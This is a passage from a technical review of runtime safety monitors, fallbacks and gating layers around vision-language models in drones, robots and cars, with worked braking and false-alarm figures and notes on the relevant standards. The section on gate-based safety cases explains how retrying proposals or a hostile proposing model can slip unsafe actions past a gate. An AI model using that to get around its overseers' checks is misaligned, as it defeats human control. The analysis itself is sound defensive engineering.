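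The 100% figure measures whether the drone reached the chosen region, not whether the model chose well. In a separate test using written descriptions of scenes, GPT-4 with reasoning chose a fallback in 89% of hazardous anomalies and 10% of harmless ones. The planner would have carried out the wrong decisions as reliably as the right ones.

AESOP's mathematical guarantee also requires that a recovery path exists at the start, that the drone moves as its model predicts, that it can remain safely in each recovery region, and that the answer arrives within K. For the physical drone, the researchers set K to 4.3 seconds, the 95th percentile of response times in 500 test queries, so about 1 answer in 20 would be late. None was late in their flights, but these involved few queries, and the researchers leave the response to a timeout for future work. At the 90 false alarms an hour calculated earlier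 for the example car, four or five queries would time out every hour. A typed decision model could make K much smaller, but the planner would still need a limit on response time and a default action when an answer is late.

### Fallbacks prepared in advance

AESOP's designers have to list the recovery regions by hand. FORTRESS, the system presented in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), finds them while the machine is running. During normal operation, slow models occasionally identify possible fallback goals and anticipate ways the machine could fail. When a monitor triggers a fallback, a fast planner computes a path to one of the goals and avoids regions that seem dangerous because of what they contain. Ganai and colleagues report that FORTRESS classified hazards more accurately than a slow reasoning model queried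 at the moment of the alarm. It also improved safety and planning success in simulation and on quadrotor hardware.

For the example car, a prepared goal could be the hard shoulder, a lay-by or the next exit. Preparing the goal in advance lets the slow reasoning happen when nothing is urgent, but the goal can become outdated. At 20 m/s, the car passes a lay-by 400 m ahead in 20 seconds, and another car may have parked in it before then. The safety controller therefore has to check that the goal is still ahead, reachable and empty before committing to it.

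### A monitor that made driving worse

Adding a safety layer can also do harm, as *Causal Scene Narration* reports for a monitor based on Simplex. The researchers gave a driving model called LMDrive better text descriptions of hazards, such as an instruction to turn left but yield to a pedestrian 12 m away, which raised its driving score in CARLA by 31%. They then added the monitor, which was meant to step in when the model's steering conflicted with the instructed direction. It never detected a conflict, but its limits on the control commands still applied. These limits cut short evasive manoeuvres that the better descriptions had prompted, and the driving score fell.

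The limits probably looked harmless because they were separate from the monitor's decision to intervene. A team can check for such limits by comparing every command before and after the safety controller and counting the changes made while no alarm was active. If the flag only triggers a fallback, that count should be zero.

A switching monitor also needs a minimum intervention time. Without one, a flag that alternates between "unusual" and "normal" would make the example car brake and release every 2 seconds. If each alarm keeps the fallback active for 6 seconds, the car returns to normal only after three records without an alarm. But 90 separate false alarms an hour would keep the car in its fallback for 9 minutes of every hour. Long intervention times are therefore acceptable only for mild fallbacks, such as a slightly lower speed.

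### Turning four labels into limits

In VLM-CASE, Yang and colleagues use the record to calculate the safety envelope, not to trigger anything. They convert its four labels into two numbers, the friction coefficient μ and the forward observability o. The road surface label determines μ, which limits the total braking and steering force the tyres can produce. They set μ to 0.8 for dry roads, 0.4 for wet roads and 0.2 for snow. The labels for weather, time of day and artificial lighting each have a visibility score between 0 and 1, and o is the average of these scores, with lighting included only at night.

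Friction limits braking and steering together:

√(a_x² + a_y²) ≤ μg,

where a_x is the acceleration along the road, a_y is the acceleration across it and g is 9.81 m/s². At 20 m/s on a bend with a radius of 250 m, steering alone takes 1.6 m/s². That leaves 7.7 m/s² for braking on a dry road, 3.6 m/s² on a wet one and 1.1 m/s² on snow. A separate constraint uses the same friction limit to keep the car from drifting out of its lane.

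The minimum distance to the vehicle ahead comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules:

d = vρ + ½āρ² + (v + āρ)²/2b − v_L²/2b_L + Δ.

Here v is the car's speed and ρ is its response time, during which it might still accelerate at ā. It then brakes at b, which is μg or the limit of the brakes, whichever is lower. The vehicle ahead travels at v_L and can brake at up to b_L. The margin Δ increases as speed rises and visibility worsens, and it is zero when o is 1.

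Twenty times a second, a predictive controller looks for the best command that meets all these constraints. It uses the most recent labels and never waits for the model.

Without further training, Qwen3-VL-8B got all four labels right in 42.5% of test images and the road surface right in 84.5%. After training on 8,448 labelled frames from the simulator, it got all four right in 98.3% and the road surface right in 99.4%, with an average response time of 1.18 seconds. The test frames came from the same simulator and mix of conditions, so real roads would almost certainly be harder. Even at 99.4%, the example car would receive about ten records an hour with the wrong road surface.

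In the hardest driving test, the vehicle ahead braked suddenly to a stop. This table shows the share of successful runs:

| Controller | Dry, clear day | Wet, rainy night | Snow, clear night |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety envelope | 100% | 50% | 6% |
| Model adjusts the controller's goals, no envelope | 100% | 78% | 50% |
| Envelope fixed for dry roads and clear views | 100% | 94% | 50% |
| Envelope adapts to visibility only | 100% | 100% | 50% |
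| Envelope adapts to friction only | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Envelope adapts to both | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The friction label clearly helps on snow. With no vehicle ahead, VLM-CASE slowed before the bends and completed all 18 runs on snow, while the fixed envelope completed only 6. The evidence for the visibility labels is weaker. Each cell in the table represents 18 runs, so the difference between 94% and 100% on the wet road is a single run. Those 18 runs cover only six combinations of map and speed, each repeated three times.

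Visibility changed how the car drove. Behind a vehicle at constant speed, the average gap widened from 24 m on a clear day to 48 m on an unlit night. The larger gap let the car brake gently when the vehicle ahead stopped, which left more grip for steering. The friction-only version failed once on the wet road because the car braked hard and used up the grip it needed to steer.

### What the guarantee assumes about the record

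Yang and colleagues describe the car's motion as formally bounded at all times. The bound applies to the envelope that the controller calculates, which is correct only if the true friction is at least as high as the value from the record. The proof takes μ as given, so it doesn't cover a road wrongly recorded as dry.

From 20 m/s, the braking distance v²/(2μg) is:

| μ | Braking distance |
|---|---|
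| 0.8 (dry) | 25.5 m |
| 0.4 (wet) | 51.0 m |
| 0.3 (a less slippery snow surface) | 68.0 m |
| 0.2 (snow in VLM-CASE) | 101.9 m |

Suppose the record reports "dry" but the true value of μ is 0.3. The safety controller lets the car continue until it is 25.5 m from a stationary obstacle, then brakes as hard as it can. The tyres can provide only 2.9 m/s² instead of 7.8 m/s², so the car is still travelling at 15.8 m/s, or 57 km/h, when it hits the obstacle. In general, if the controller brakes at the last moment it considers safe, the impact speed is

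v√(1 − μ_true/μ_reported).

The driving results include a fair proxy for this error. The version that adapts only to visibility always assumes dry friction, so on snow it behaves like a car whose road-surface field is stuck at "dry". It failed in half of its runs by sliding out of its lane, though the gap was usually large enough to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead. A false "dry" may therefore cause an accident on a bend before any obstacle appears. The researchers did not test occasional misreadings, so the results don't show how much harm a single false record does before the next one corrects it.

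The opposite error, falsely reporting "snow" on a dry road, is less dangerous but makes the car slow down unnecessarily. The speed from which a car can stop within a given distance is proportional to √μ, so the controller would have to slow the car from 20 m/s to 10 m/s to keep the same calculated stopping distance. On a motorway, that could cause a collision from behind.

A correct record can also arrive too late. If snow comes into view just after the camera has taken a frame, VLM-CASE takes up to 2 seconds to send the next frame and 1.18 seconds to answer. At 20 m/s, the car travels 64 m in that time. It then needs another 50 m to slow to 10 m/s at a moderate 3 m/s². The snow therefore has to be visible from about 114 m away, and the model has to label the snowy road ahead rather than the dry road directly in front of the car, but a single road-surface label can't show where the surface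 changes.

As written, the rule for following distance permits every command if the gap is large enough and none if it is too small. With a gap of 40 m, the car may be well inside the dry envelope but far outside the snow envelope, so changing the label from "dry" to "snow" may also leave the controller with no permitted command. The controller needs a separate rule for this case, such as braking as hard as the new friction limit and the steering allow until the gap is large enough again.

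### Limiting what a false record can relax

*Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation* describes AlphaAdj, which gives the model less power to do harm. A small robot drives towards a goal, and a control barrier function keeps it away from obstacles. The function is

h = d² − R²,

where d is the distance between the centres of the robot and the obstacle, and R is the smallest distance allowed. The controller only accepts commands for which

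dh/dt ≥ −αh.

As h gets smaller, the robot has to approach more slowly. If the obstacle stays still and the robot follows its commands exactly, h stays above zero for any positive α. The value of α affects only how quickly the robot may approach. The model chooses α indirectly, through a caution score between 0 and 1, so a wrong score can't by itself drive the robot into a stationary obstacle. This is the main advantage over VLM-CASE, which uses the model's answer to calculate a safe distance.

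The obstacle may move, however, so a high α is still risky near a person. AlphaAdj therefore limits α with a cap based only on clearance and speed:

α_cap = [0.20 + 0.40(m/1.5)²] / (1 + v/0.5),

where m is the clearance in metres, counted up to 1.5, and v is the speed in m/s. The controller keeps the result between 0.20 and 0.60. When the robot is stationary and has 1.5 m of clearance, the cap is 0.60. At 0.25 m/s, it is 0.40 with the same clearance and 0.20 with half of it. The caution score can reduce α to as little as 0.10 but can never raise it above the cap. If the model gives a person 0.75 m away a score of zero, α is 0.20 at that speed, not 0.60.

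In simulation, the robot left 0.41 m more space around a person than around a harmless object in the same position. Controllers that used only geometry treated the two identically. In a cluttered warehouse where a stationary person suddenly started walking, AlphaAdj avoided a collision in every trial, while the controller that used the cap alone hit the person every time. The scores were not very distinct: 0.51 for a person, 0.36 for a cardboard box and 0.55 for a hospital bed.

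When the score is missing, AlphaAdj sets α to the cap, as it would for a score indicating no need for caution. The controller then behaves as it did with the cap alone, when collisions occurred. The cap ensures that a faulty record is no worse than having no model, but that was not safe enough for the moving person. A more cautious default would hold α at its lowest value whenever a moving obstacle is nearby and no valid score is available.

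The example car could use a similar cap on friction. If the outside temperature is below 3 °C, the safety controller could limit μ to 0.4 regardless of the record. If the record wrongly listed a surface with a μ of 0.3 as "dry", the car would then start to brake 51 m from the obstacle and hit it at 10 m/s instead of 15.8 m/s, with 40% of the energy. The cap would also make the car keep longer gaps on cold, dry days. A lower cap would prevent the collision but restrict the car more, so the designer has to decide how much of the model's benefit to give up.

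Wheel measurements can provide another cap. Yang and colleagues note that wheel slip indicates friction only for the surface already under the car. It can't be used to detect snow ahead, but it can stop the safety controller from accepting "dry" once the tyres have begun to slide.

### When there is no current record

If a record is missing, invalid or too old, the safety controller has three basic options:

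| Response | Where it works | Risk for the example car |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the last value | The value changes slowly, or an old value can't break a limit | The road changes from dry to snow |
| Assume the worst | The machine can operate within the strictest limits | A sudden slowdown in traffic |
| Hand over | Another component or person is ready to take control | Nobody is ready, or the other component has the same fault |

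In *LLM-Steered Power Allocation for Parallel QPSK-AWGN Channels* (Wadayama, 2026), a language model reads the state of eight simulated radio channels and an instruction such as "Maximize total throughput". It then sets each channel's priority and the total power budget. A fast optimiser divides the power and scales back any allocation that exceeds the budget. If the model doesn't answer, or the program can't parse its answer, the optimiser keeps using the previous settings.

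This is reasonable because an outdated priority wastes capacity but can't break the power limit, and the program keeps the budget within a safe range. In the example car, "dry" describes a particular stretch of road. If the safety controller keeps using that value for too long, the limit itself becomes wrong.

Wadayama also smooths the model's output by averaging each new setting with the old one. Smoothing friction values this way would be dangerous. If the record changes from "dry" to "snow", the averaged friction coefficient is 0.5 after the first snow record, 0.35 after the second and 0.275 after the third. After the first, the car would allow 41 m for a stop that takes 102 m. The safety controller should apply stricter limits immediately and use smoothing only when relaxing them.

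The acceptable age of a record depends on what it describes. AlphaAdj discards a score after 1.8 seconds, but it starts counting when the answer arrives, not when the image is captured. This makes little difference when an answer takes 0.16 seconds. In the car, the same rule would ignore a full second of delay, and an answer stuck in the network for 10 seconds would count as new. The car's record includes the capture time, which avoids this problem.

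For the road surface, a limit based on distance makes more sense than one based on time. Suppose the camera has a clear view of the next 100 m of road. At 20 m/s, the car reaches the end of that stretch 5 seconds after the picture is taken. A record is normally up to 3 seconds old when the next one replaces it, or up to 5 seconds old if one is missing, so the car can just tolerate one missing record. If fog reduces the clear view to 50 m, the car reaches the end of the stretch after 2.5 seconds, possibly before the next record arrives even when none is missing. It has to slow to below 17 m/s to stay on road that the latest record describes, and slow further to be able to stop within that stretch.

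A time limit still makes sense for objects, because an animal can enter the lane at any moment. In AlphaAdj, if the robot turns away from an obstacle to avoid it, the controller also keeps the last caution score until the robot has passed that obstacle or another one becomes more urgent. Otherwise, the controller would drop the score as soon as the robot began to turn. The 1.8-second limit still applies.

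A car can assume the worst without emergency braking. With 60 m of clear road, a car that might be on snow has to slow from 20 m/s to 15.3 m/s. This takes about 5 seconds at 1 m/s², half the snow limit of 2 m/s². On a straight with 100 m of clear road, the car hardly has to slow at all. The change in speed is small if the car starts slowing early, which is a good reason not to hold an old value until the last moment.

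The system can hand control to ordinary software, such as a controller that uses only radar and measured wheel slip, or to a human driver. If the driver needs 5 seconds to take control, the car travels another 100 m, so it still needs a default that keeps it safe on its own over that distance.

Combining the three responses gives a rule for the example car:

| Age of the last valid record | Response |
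|---|---|
| Up to 3 seconds | Use it normally |
| 3 to 5 seconds | Keep the current limits and don't relax any of them |
| More than 5 seconds | Assume snow and poor visibility, and slow gently |
| More than 30 seconds | Ask the driver to take over, or leave the road at the next safe place |

These times assume good visibility and have to be shorter in fog. An invalid record should count as missing and not reset the age. Otherwise, a model that returned only invalid records could keep the last "dry" in force for the rest of the journey. Yang and colleagues check that each answer is valid JSON with permitted labels, but they don't specify what the car does when the check fails.

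### When stopping is the hazard

Stopping is often unsafe on a motorway, though many designs treat it as the safe default. Suppose another car is following the example car 20 m behind at the same speed, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. If both cars brake equally hard to a stop, they collide, because the following car travels 30 m before it starts to brake. If the example car slows at 2 m/s² instead, the gap shrinks by only about 2 m before the other driver reacts.

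Even if the car brakes gently, it can be hit from behind once it is stationary in a live lane. A vehicle approaching at 30 m/s, with the same reaction time, needs 102 m to stop on a dry road and 274 m on snow. If its driver can see only 100 m through fog, a collision is likely on either surface. Snow and fog are also the conditions in which the monitor is most likely to trigger a fallback, so a rule that always stops the car would often stop it when stopping is most dangerous.

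A formal guarantee may not rule out stopping in a dangerous place. AESOP requires that the machine can remain in a recovery region without breaking its constraints. A car parked in the fast lane meets that requirement unless the designer has included other traffic in the constraints. A stopped car can become an obstacle, whereas a landed drone is usually out of the way.

A stop can also reproduce the fault that the monitor was meant to prevent. On the motorway with the billboard, if the monitor correctly reports "unusual" and the fallback is to stop, the car stops in the live lane anyway. Returning control to the normal controller, which brakes for the sign, has the same result. The car needs a third option, which is to ignore the sign and keep moving with the traffic. To choose between such responses, the safety controller has to read the descriptive fields as well as the flag:

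| Content of the record | Suitable fallback |
|---|---|
| Stop sign on a billboard | Ignore the sign, stay in the lane and match the traffic |
| Traffic lights on a truck | Ignore the lights and follow at a normal distance |
| Debris or a fire hose in the lane | Slow down, then stop or change lanes if the adjacent lane is clear |
| Scene unclear in two records in a row | Slow gently and widen the gap |
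| No valid record for a long time | Leave at the next exit or use the hard shoulder |

Ignoring a sign is the most dangerous entry in this table, because if the model mistakes a real stop sign at a junction for a picture, the car drives through it. A record that lets the car do something the normal controller would have prevented has more authority than one that only triggers a stop. The safety controller should grant that authority only if another source agrees, such as a map showing that the car is on a motorway. Otherwise, it should slow the car so that there is still time to stop when the next record arrives.

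## Judging whether the complete loop is fit for use

A monitor with a low miss rate can still be part of an unsafe loop, for example if its fallback is to stop in a motorway lane. An acceptance test therefore has to cover the record, the safety controller and the manoeuvre together. For the example car, it could have five steps:

1. Name each hazard as an event on the road, such as "the car stops in a live lane because of a picture of a stop sign" or "the car hits an obstacle because it assumes too much grip".
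2. Write down everything the record may change. In the example car, it can trigger a fallback, set the friction limit and, if a map agrees, cancel the response to a sign.
3. List the record errors that could reach the brakes, throttle or steering through those changes. A false "dry" on snow belongs on the list. Mistaking a cyclist for a pedestrian doesn't, because both count as "ordinary_traffic".
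4. Inject each of these errors and observe what the car does.
5. Compare the complete loop, including its interventions, with the same car without the monitor.

The team should set the pass limits before it sees any results.

### Injecting false records

Fault injection means deliberately putting an error into a system to see what happens. Here, the team replaces the model's record with a false one while a simulated car drives through a known scene. The test can run without the model, and it shows the consequences of errors that might not occur even once in a month of driving.

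| False record | Scene | The car fails if it |
|---|---|---|
| "dry", in one record or in all of them | Snow, with an obstacle ahead | hits the obstacle or leaves its lane |
| "normal_mount" for a billboard | Motorway | stops in a live lane |
| "picture_or_screen" for a real stop sign | Junction | drives through |
| "unusual" in every record | Ordinary motorway traffic | slows so much that another car hits it |
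| An old record with a new capture time | Dry road that turns to snow | keeps the dry limits |

The danger of an error depends partly on how long it lasts. Suppose the car is driving at 10 m/s on snow when a single false "dry" arrives. If the normal controller accelerates at 1 m/s² until the next record corrects the error 2 seconds later, the car reaches 12 m/s and its braking distance grows from 25 m to 37 m. A safety controller that waits for several matching records before relaxing a limit would keep the limit in place through this error, but would relax it if the false "dry" persisted for the whole journey.

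The results show which errors the rest of the loop can tolerate and which only the model's accuracy prevents. The team has to change the design to eliminate the second kind, perhaps by adding a map or a thermometer, or show that these errors are rare enough to accept.

### Whether an alarm is worth acting on

The final comparison is difficult on a real road because nobody knows what would have happened without the intervention. A simulator can return to the same point and run both cases. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) ran 1,562 attempts at simulated robot-arm tasks, saving the complete state at regular points. They restored these states and let the robot either continue or first run a short recovery script, in which it paused, released any object it was holding and drew back. This produced 128,340 alternative endings, which they call counterfactual branches.

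The branches show that an alarm's usefulness depends on the response to it. In one group of 66 failed attempts, 14 had a point at which the robot still had at least a 50% chance of succeeding if it continued. Using the recovery script instead raised that number to 33. But for a deliberately weakened robot, the script lowered the number from 51 to 41 out of 87 failed attempts.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues then put a price on a simpler response, which is to stop the attempt, reset the scene and start again. One reset costs 1 unit, and the time for a typical successful attempt costs 0.1. A correct alarm saves the rest of an attempt that would have failed anyway, while a false alarm costs a reset and a new attempt. The two balance at a false-alarm rate of

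f* = [p/(1 − p)] × dc(T − t)/(Δ + C).

Here p is the share of attempts that fail, d is the share of failures that raise an alarm, c is the cost of one time step, T is the length of a failed attempt and t is the average time of the alarm. Δ is the cost of a needless reset, minus the time saved by ending that attempt early, and C is the expected cost of completing the task without a monitor.

For one monitor, which raised an alarm when the arm had stopped making progress, the figures work out as follows:

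- It caught 87.9% of failures, on average at step 133 of 220. The 87 steps saved are worth 0.090 units, or 0.079 after allowing for missed failures.
- With 13.7% of attempts failing, there are 0.159 failures for every success, so the saving per successful attempt is about 0.0125 units.
- A false alarm costs 0.944 + 0.297 = 1.24 units.
- The break-even rate is therefore 0.0125/1.24, or 1.0%.

The monitor's false-alarm rate was 7.25%, although the researchers had set its threshold to give 5% on separate data. Acting on its alarms raised the cost of each completed task by 0.0835 units, or 28%. A rule that used no sensors and stopped every attempt at step 168 cost only 0.0038 units more than never intervening. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would be worth using only if its false-alarm rate were below about 3%.

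Across all the monitors, detection and timing measures were favourable in 61 of 75 cases, but none of the 15 tests of the monitors' effect on cost showed an improvement over never intervening. These counts overlap, so they aren't independent evidence, and a lack of improvement doesn't always prove harm. Still, they show that detection scores can be misleading. Every failure in the experiment was a timeout, so failed attempts always lasted longer than successful ones, and a score based only on elapsed time separated the two perfectly. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restricted the comparison to the early part of each attempt, the progress monitor's score fell from 0.979 to 0.637, where 0.5 is chance.

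Responding to alarms with the recovery script, which is gentler than a reset, cut the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but this was not enough to show a benefit on the two main sets of tasks. Alarms were also more useful when failures were common. On the weakened robot, one monitor reduced costs in three of six evaluations.

The percentages don't apply to a car, because nothing broke in these experiments and a failure only wasted time. A collision does far more harm than a needless slowdown, which makes more false alarms acceptable. The method is still useful for a car, and it changes the earlier result that acting on the example car's alarms makes sense if a miss does more than about 55 times as much harm as a needless intervention. That result assumed the fallback always prevents the harm. If the fallback prevents it in only half of the detected hazards, because the alarm comes too late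 or the manoeuvre doesn't help, the ratio has to exceed 111.

### Checks that a good score cannot offset

In an average score, a good diagnosis can offset a dangerous action. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to prevent this when testing language models that advise the operators of an industrial plant. The draft white paper, from the company Refiant and Imperial College London, reports no model results, so it provides no evidence about how well such systems perform.

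The model's advice takes the form of an action record, which contains the proposed action, the diagnosis, the evidence and the model's authority. Ordinary code then applies five gates. The examples concern a chemical reactor that has lost cooling:

| Gate | Question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Is the record complete and valid? | A required field is missing |
| T1 | Is the evidence valid and consistent with the plant's state? | The advice relies on a suspect flow measurement |
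| T2 | Does the record address the hazard well enough to justify the action, or else pass the decision upward? | The record misses the cooling loss and doesn't escalate |
| T3 | Do the procedures and the model's authority permit the action? | The model orders a valve change when it may only advise |
| T4 | Are the physical consequences acceptable? | The action takes effect after the reactor has crossed a safety limit |

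A record that fails any gate gets no overall score, rather than a zero. A record that passes all five gets a weighted average of its scores for T1 to T5, where T5 measures how useful the action is. The weights are 0.15, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.20. Without the gates, an action the model was not authorized to take could still score 0.80, because a zero on T3 would take only 0.20 off an otherwise perfect score.

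"Verify", "hold" and "escalate" count as proper actions when the evidence is poor or the model lacks authority. In one test case for a distillation column, the only acceptable answer is to escalate. The plant's profile or the evaluator's settings determine T4's time horizon, so a model can't pass by considering only the next few seconds.

Misra and colleagues have written profiles for only two processes, the reactor and the column, and they acknowledge that incomplete procedures or unsuitable plant models would produce misleading verdicts. In the example car, T1 would be the hardest gate to build. Code can confirm that a value came from the right camera at the right time, but a false "dry" would pass that check.

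### A safety case that rests on the gate

A safety case is the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. One is hard to write for a large model, and each update to the model could invalidate it. The alternative is to base the safety case on a gate, an independent program between the model and the actuators that passes only the actions it can justify. This extends the Simplex arrangement to models that can propose many actions.

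Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, work out when the argument holds. Nothing may reach the actuators without passing the gate, and engineers must have certified the fallback separately. The gate must also determine a whole set of permitted actions that contains no unsafe one. The probability of breaking a safety rule is then at most

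α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η,

where α_t is the probability that the permitted set contains an unsafe action at step t, and η covers any remaining risk in the fallback and the design-time analysis. The model that proposes the actions doesn't appear in the formula. A team could replace it, even with a hostile one, and the limit would stay the same. A poor model would only trigger the fallback more often.

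Checking proposals one at a time gives weaker protection when the model can retry. Suppose a gate wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe proposals, and the model keeps trying until one passes. If the errors are independent, the probability that the gate accepts at least one of k unsafe proposals is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 40% for 10 proposals and 92% for 50. Retrying is a normal way to use a model, so this can happen even if the model isn't hostile.

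The argument also assumes that the gate can distinguish safe situations from unsafe ones. Suppose an action is safe in one state and unsafe in another, such as driving at the dry-road limit on dry asphalt and on black ice. Let α be the probability that the gate permits the action where it is unsafe, and β the probability that it refuses the action where it is safe. Let δ measure how well the gate's information separates the two states, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Wan and colleagues prove that

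α + β + δ ≥ 1.

If the gate cannot distinguish the two states, δ is 0. A gate that never permits the action in the unsafe state must then also block it in the safe state.

Suppose the example car's safety controller acts as the gate and gets its information about the road surface only from the record. The model returns "dry" on 98% of dry roads and, because black ice is hard to see, on 60% of icy ones (invented figures). Then δ is 0.98 − 0.60 = 0.38, so α + β is at least 0.62 for any rule based on the record. A gate that follows the record permits dry-road driving on 60% of icy roads and refuses it on 2% of dry ones. These error rates add up to 0.62, the minimum.

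When a false "dry" is injected on snow, the gate approves a speed from which the car can't stop in time, which shows the same weakness. The gate's code is correct and independent of the normal controller, but its information depends on the model. A second gate that read the same record would also approve the speed. Replacing the model would also change the gate's error rate, so the argument loses its main advantage.

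Wan and colleagues allow a gate to use a model's output if the gate's permitted set stays safe whatever the output is. A record that can only tighten limits meets this condition. Their example of a dangerous design is a gate that skips its checks when the model reports high confidence.

If a gate can't distinguish two states, there are three safe ways to proceed:

- Rule out the dangerous state in advance, for example by not using the system when ice is possible.
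- Permit only actions that are safe in both states, such as driving slowly enough to stop even on ice.
- Hand control to the certified fallback.

The designer can also give the gate better information. Suppose the air temperature is below 3 °C on 99% of icy roads and 20% of dry ones, and is independent of the model's errors on each surface. A gate that permits dry-road driving only when the record is "dry" and the air is at least 3 °C permits it on 0.6% of icy roads instead of 60%, but also applies stricter limits on 22% of dry roads.

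### How many unusual scenes a test needs

Where only the model's accuracy prevents harm, the team has to measure how often the model fails. Suppose a monitor catches every unusual scene in a test of n independent scenes. If its true miss rate is p, the probability of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest miss rate that the test leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

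Showing that the miss rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 scenes without a miss. If the monitor misses one, the team needs about 4,700 scenes in total, and if it misses two, about 6,300.

The scenes have to be independent. If 3,000 records come from 600 scenes with five similar frames each, the test may show only that the miss rate is below 3/600, or 0.5%. At the earlier rate of 1.8 unusual records an hour and five records per scene, collecting 3,000 separate scenes on the road would take about 8,300 hours and 600,000 km of driving, so a team will probably have to stage or simulate most of the scenes.

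The result also applies only to the mixture of scenes in the test. If the test contains 30 types of anomaly with 100 scenes each, a perfect score supports an upper limit of 0.1% on the overall failure rate, but the limit for any one type is 3%. It supports no limit for a type that isn't included. These limits also don't cover deliberate manipulation, because an attacker can choose inputs on which the model fails.

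For comparison, the best model in SAVANT missed about 9% of anomalies. With error rates like this, the loop has to be safe even when the record is wrong, and the monitor can only reduce the remaining risk.

### When something changes

A new model, prompt or schema can change the errors in the record, so the test must be repeated. Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, point out that a reliability estimate holds only for the model, the machine and the kinds of input that produced it. In their example, the language-model agents in a 3D-printing system moved to a new printer and their documentation changed at the same time, which makes it hard to attribute any change in performance to one cause.

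Zheng and colleagues argue that a team need not verify the whole system again after updating a component, if the component still meets the same contracts and interface requirements. For the example car, the team might not have to verify the fallback again. But it does have to run the unusual scenes again, because the monitor's requirements include a miss rate that the team can't confirm by inspecting the interface.

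| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Model, prompt, schema or decoding software | Record accuracy, image-dependence tests, alarm threshold, complete loop |
| Safety controller or fallback | Fault injection, complete loop |
| Brakes, tyres or camera | Braking limits, complete loop, and record accuracy for a new camera |
| New region or type of road | False alarms, unusual scenes found there, complete loop |

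Once the images exist, repeating the record test on all 3,000 takes 50 minutes at 1 second per answer. But if a team reuses the images to choose between versions, a version that misses too often may pass by luck. A monitor with a true miss rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of catching all 3,000 scenes. If the team tries ten prompts with that miss rate and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. The team therefore needs to test the final version on new scenes.

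The team should also save each record before any other component acts on it. Samani and Atkeson report that when GPT-4 planned how to rearrange blocks, its first plans were valid for 40 of 100 problems. After an independent program sent the faulty plans back for revision, 88 were valid. The 88 measures the whole loop and would hide a decline in the model. When GPT-4 itself checked the plans, it accepted 38 of 45 invalid ones, so a second model isn't necessarily a useful gate.

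After release, people tend to review only the alarms, so misses go unnoticed. Reviewing a random sample of "normal" records as well would help. But if only 1 record in 1,000 is unusual, a sample of 1,000 would contain about one, so even a serious decline in detection would take a long time to notice.

### What the standards ask

ISO 21448, on hazards that arise without a fault, comes closest to the problem of a valid but false record. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *When and How Severely*, apply five of its clauses to a driving model. The last column adapts them to the example car:

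| Clause | Subject | Example car |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | Conditions in which the system is meant to operate safely | Roads, light and weather covered by the test |
| 6.4 | Severity of the harm | Impact speed after a false record |
| 6.5 | Criterion for accepting the remaining risk | Limits on miss rate and impact speed |
| 7.3 | Conditions that trigger the hazard | A billboard with a stop sign, or snow that looks like dry road |
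| 12 | Argument for release | The combined test results |

Priyadershi and Frtunikj call their analysis exploratory, because automotive standards don't yet cover models that turn images and language into driving actions.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), deals more directly with AI in cars. It addresses unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by inadequate AI outputs, which would probably include a false record. It also covers AI outside the vehicle, such as a hosted model, if it can affect the vehicle's safety. It describes properties that can support a safety case but doesn't go into particular methods such as deep neural networks. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025), from the British standards body BSI, works through an example with an object detector, which is simpler to specify than a monitor for unusual scenes.

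IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, including those in process plants. The current edition dates from 2010, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the next. The draft software part requires developers to specify each safety function and sets requirements for anyone who later modifies the software. IEC is also adding requirements on common cause failures, in which a single cause defeats several safeguards. For example, one false record defeats two gates if both read it.

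The draft divides AI software into technology classes. According to BSI, the draft applies directly to class I, but it applies to class II only together with extra requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is still in preparation. Class I is roughly the software that existing safety methods can handle, which probably excludes large vision-language models.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj's experiment shows why the acceptance criterion should include severity as well as frequency. They tested NVIDIA's Alpamayo R1 on 1,996 real driving clips, each with eight kinds of image degradation. For each type of scene, they found the highest noise level at which the average error of the planned path stayed within 15% of its normal value. They also measured how often the path changed drastically in cases where the model's written explanation had changed:

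| Scene | Highest acceptable noise level | Drastic changes, among cases with a changed explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 50 | 2.9% |
| Following a vehicle | 50 | 3.0% |
| Passing | 70 | 3.3% |
| Intersection | 70 | 8.8% |
| Stop signal | 70 | 11.8% |

Drastic changes are about four times as common at stop signals as in lane keeping, even though the average error at stop signals stays acceptable up to 70, the highest level tested. A single limit of 50 for all scenes may therefore be less cautious for stop signals than it looks from the average error. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest that failures at stop signals and intersections are rare but large, since a model that misreads a signal may go instead of stopping.

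The researchers' own counts don't really support the word "rare". The explanation changed in 25% of the stop-signal tests, a similar 26% of the lane-keeping tests, and 36% of the intersection tests. Drastic changes therefore occurred in about 2.9% of all stop-signal tests and 0.8% of lane-keeping tests. The noise limits are also uncertain. When the researchers resampled the clips, the limit for stop signals was 70 in only 56% of the resamples. A drastic change is a large departure from the path planned for the clean image, not a collision, so the study can't show how many of these paths would have caused harm.
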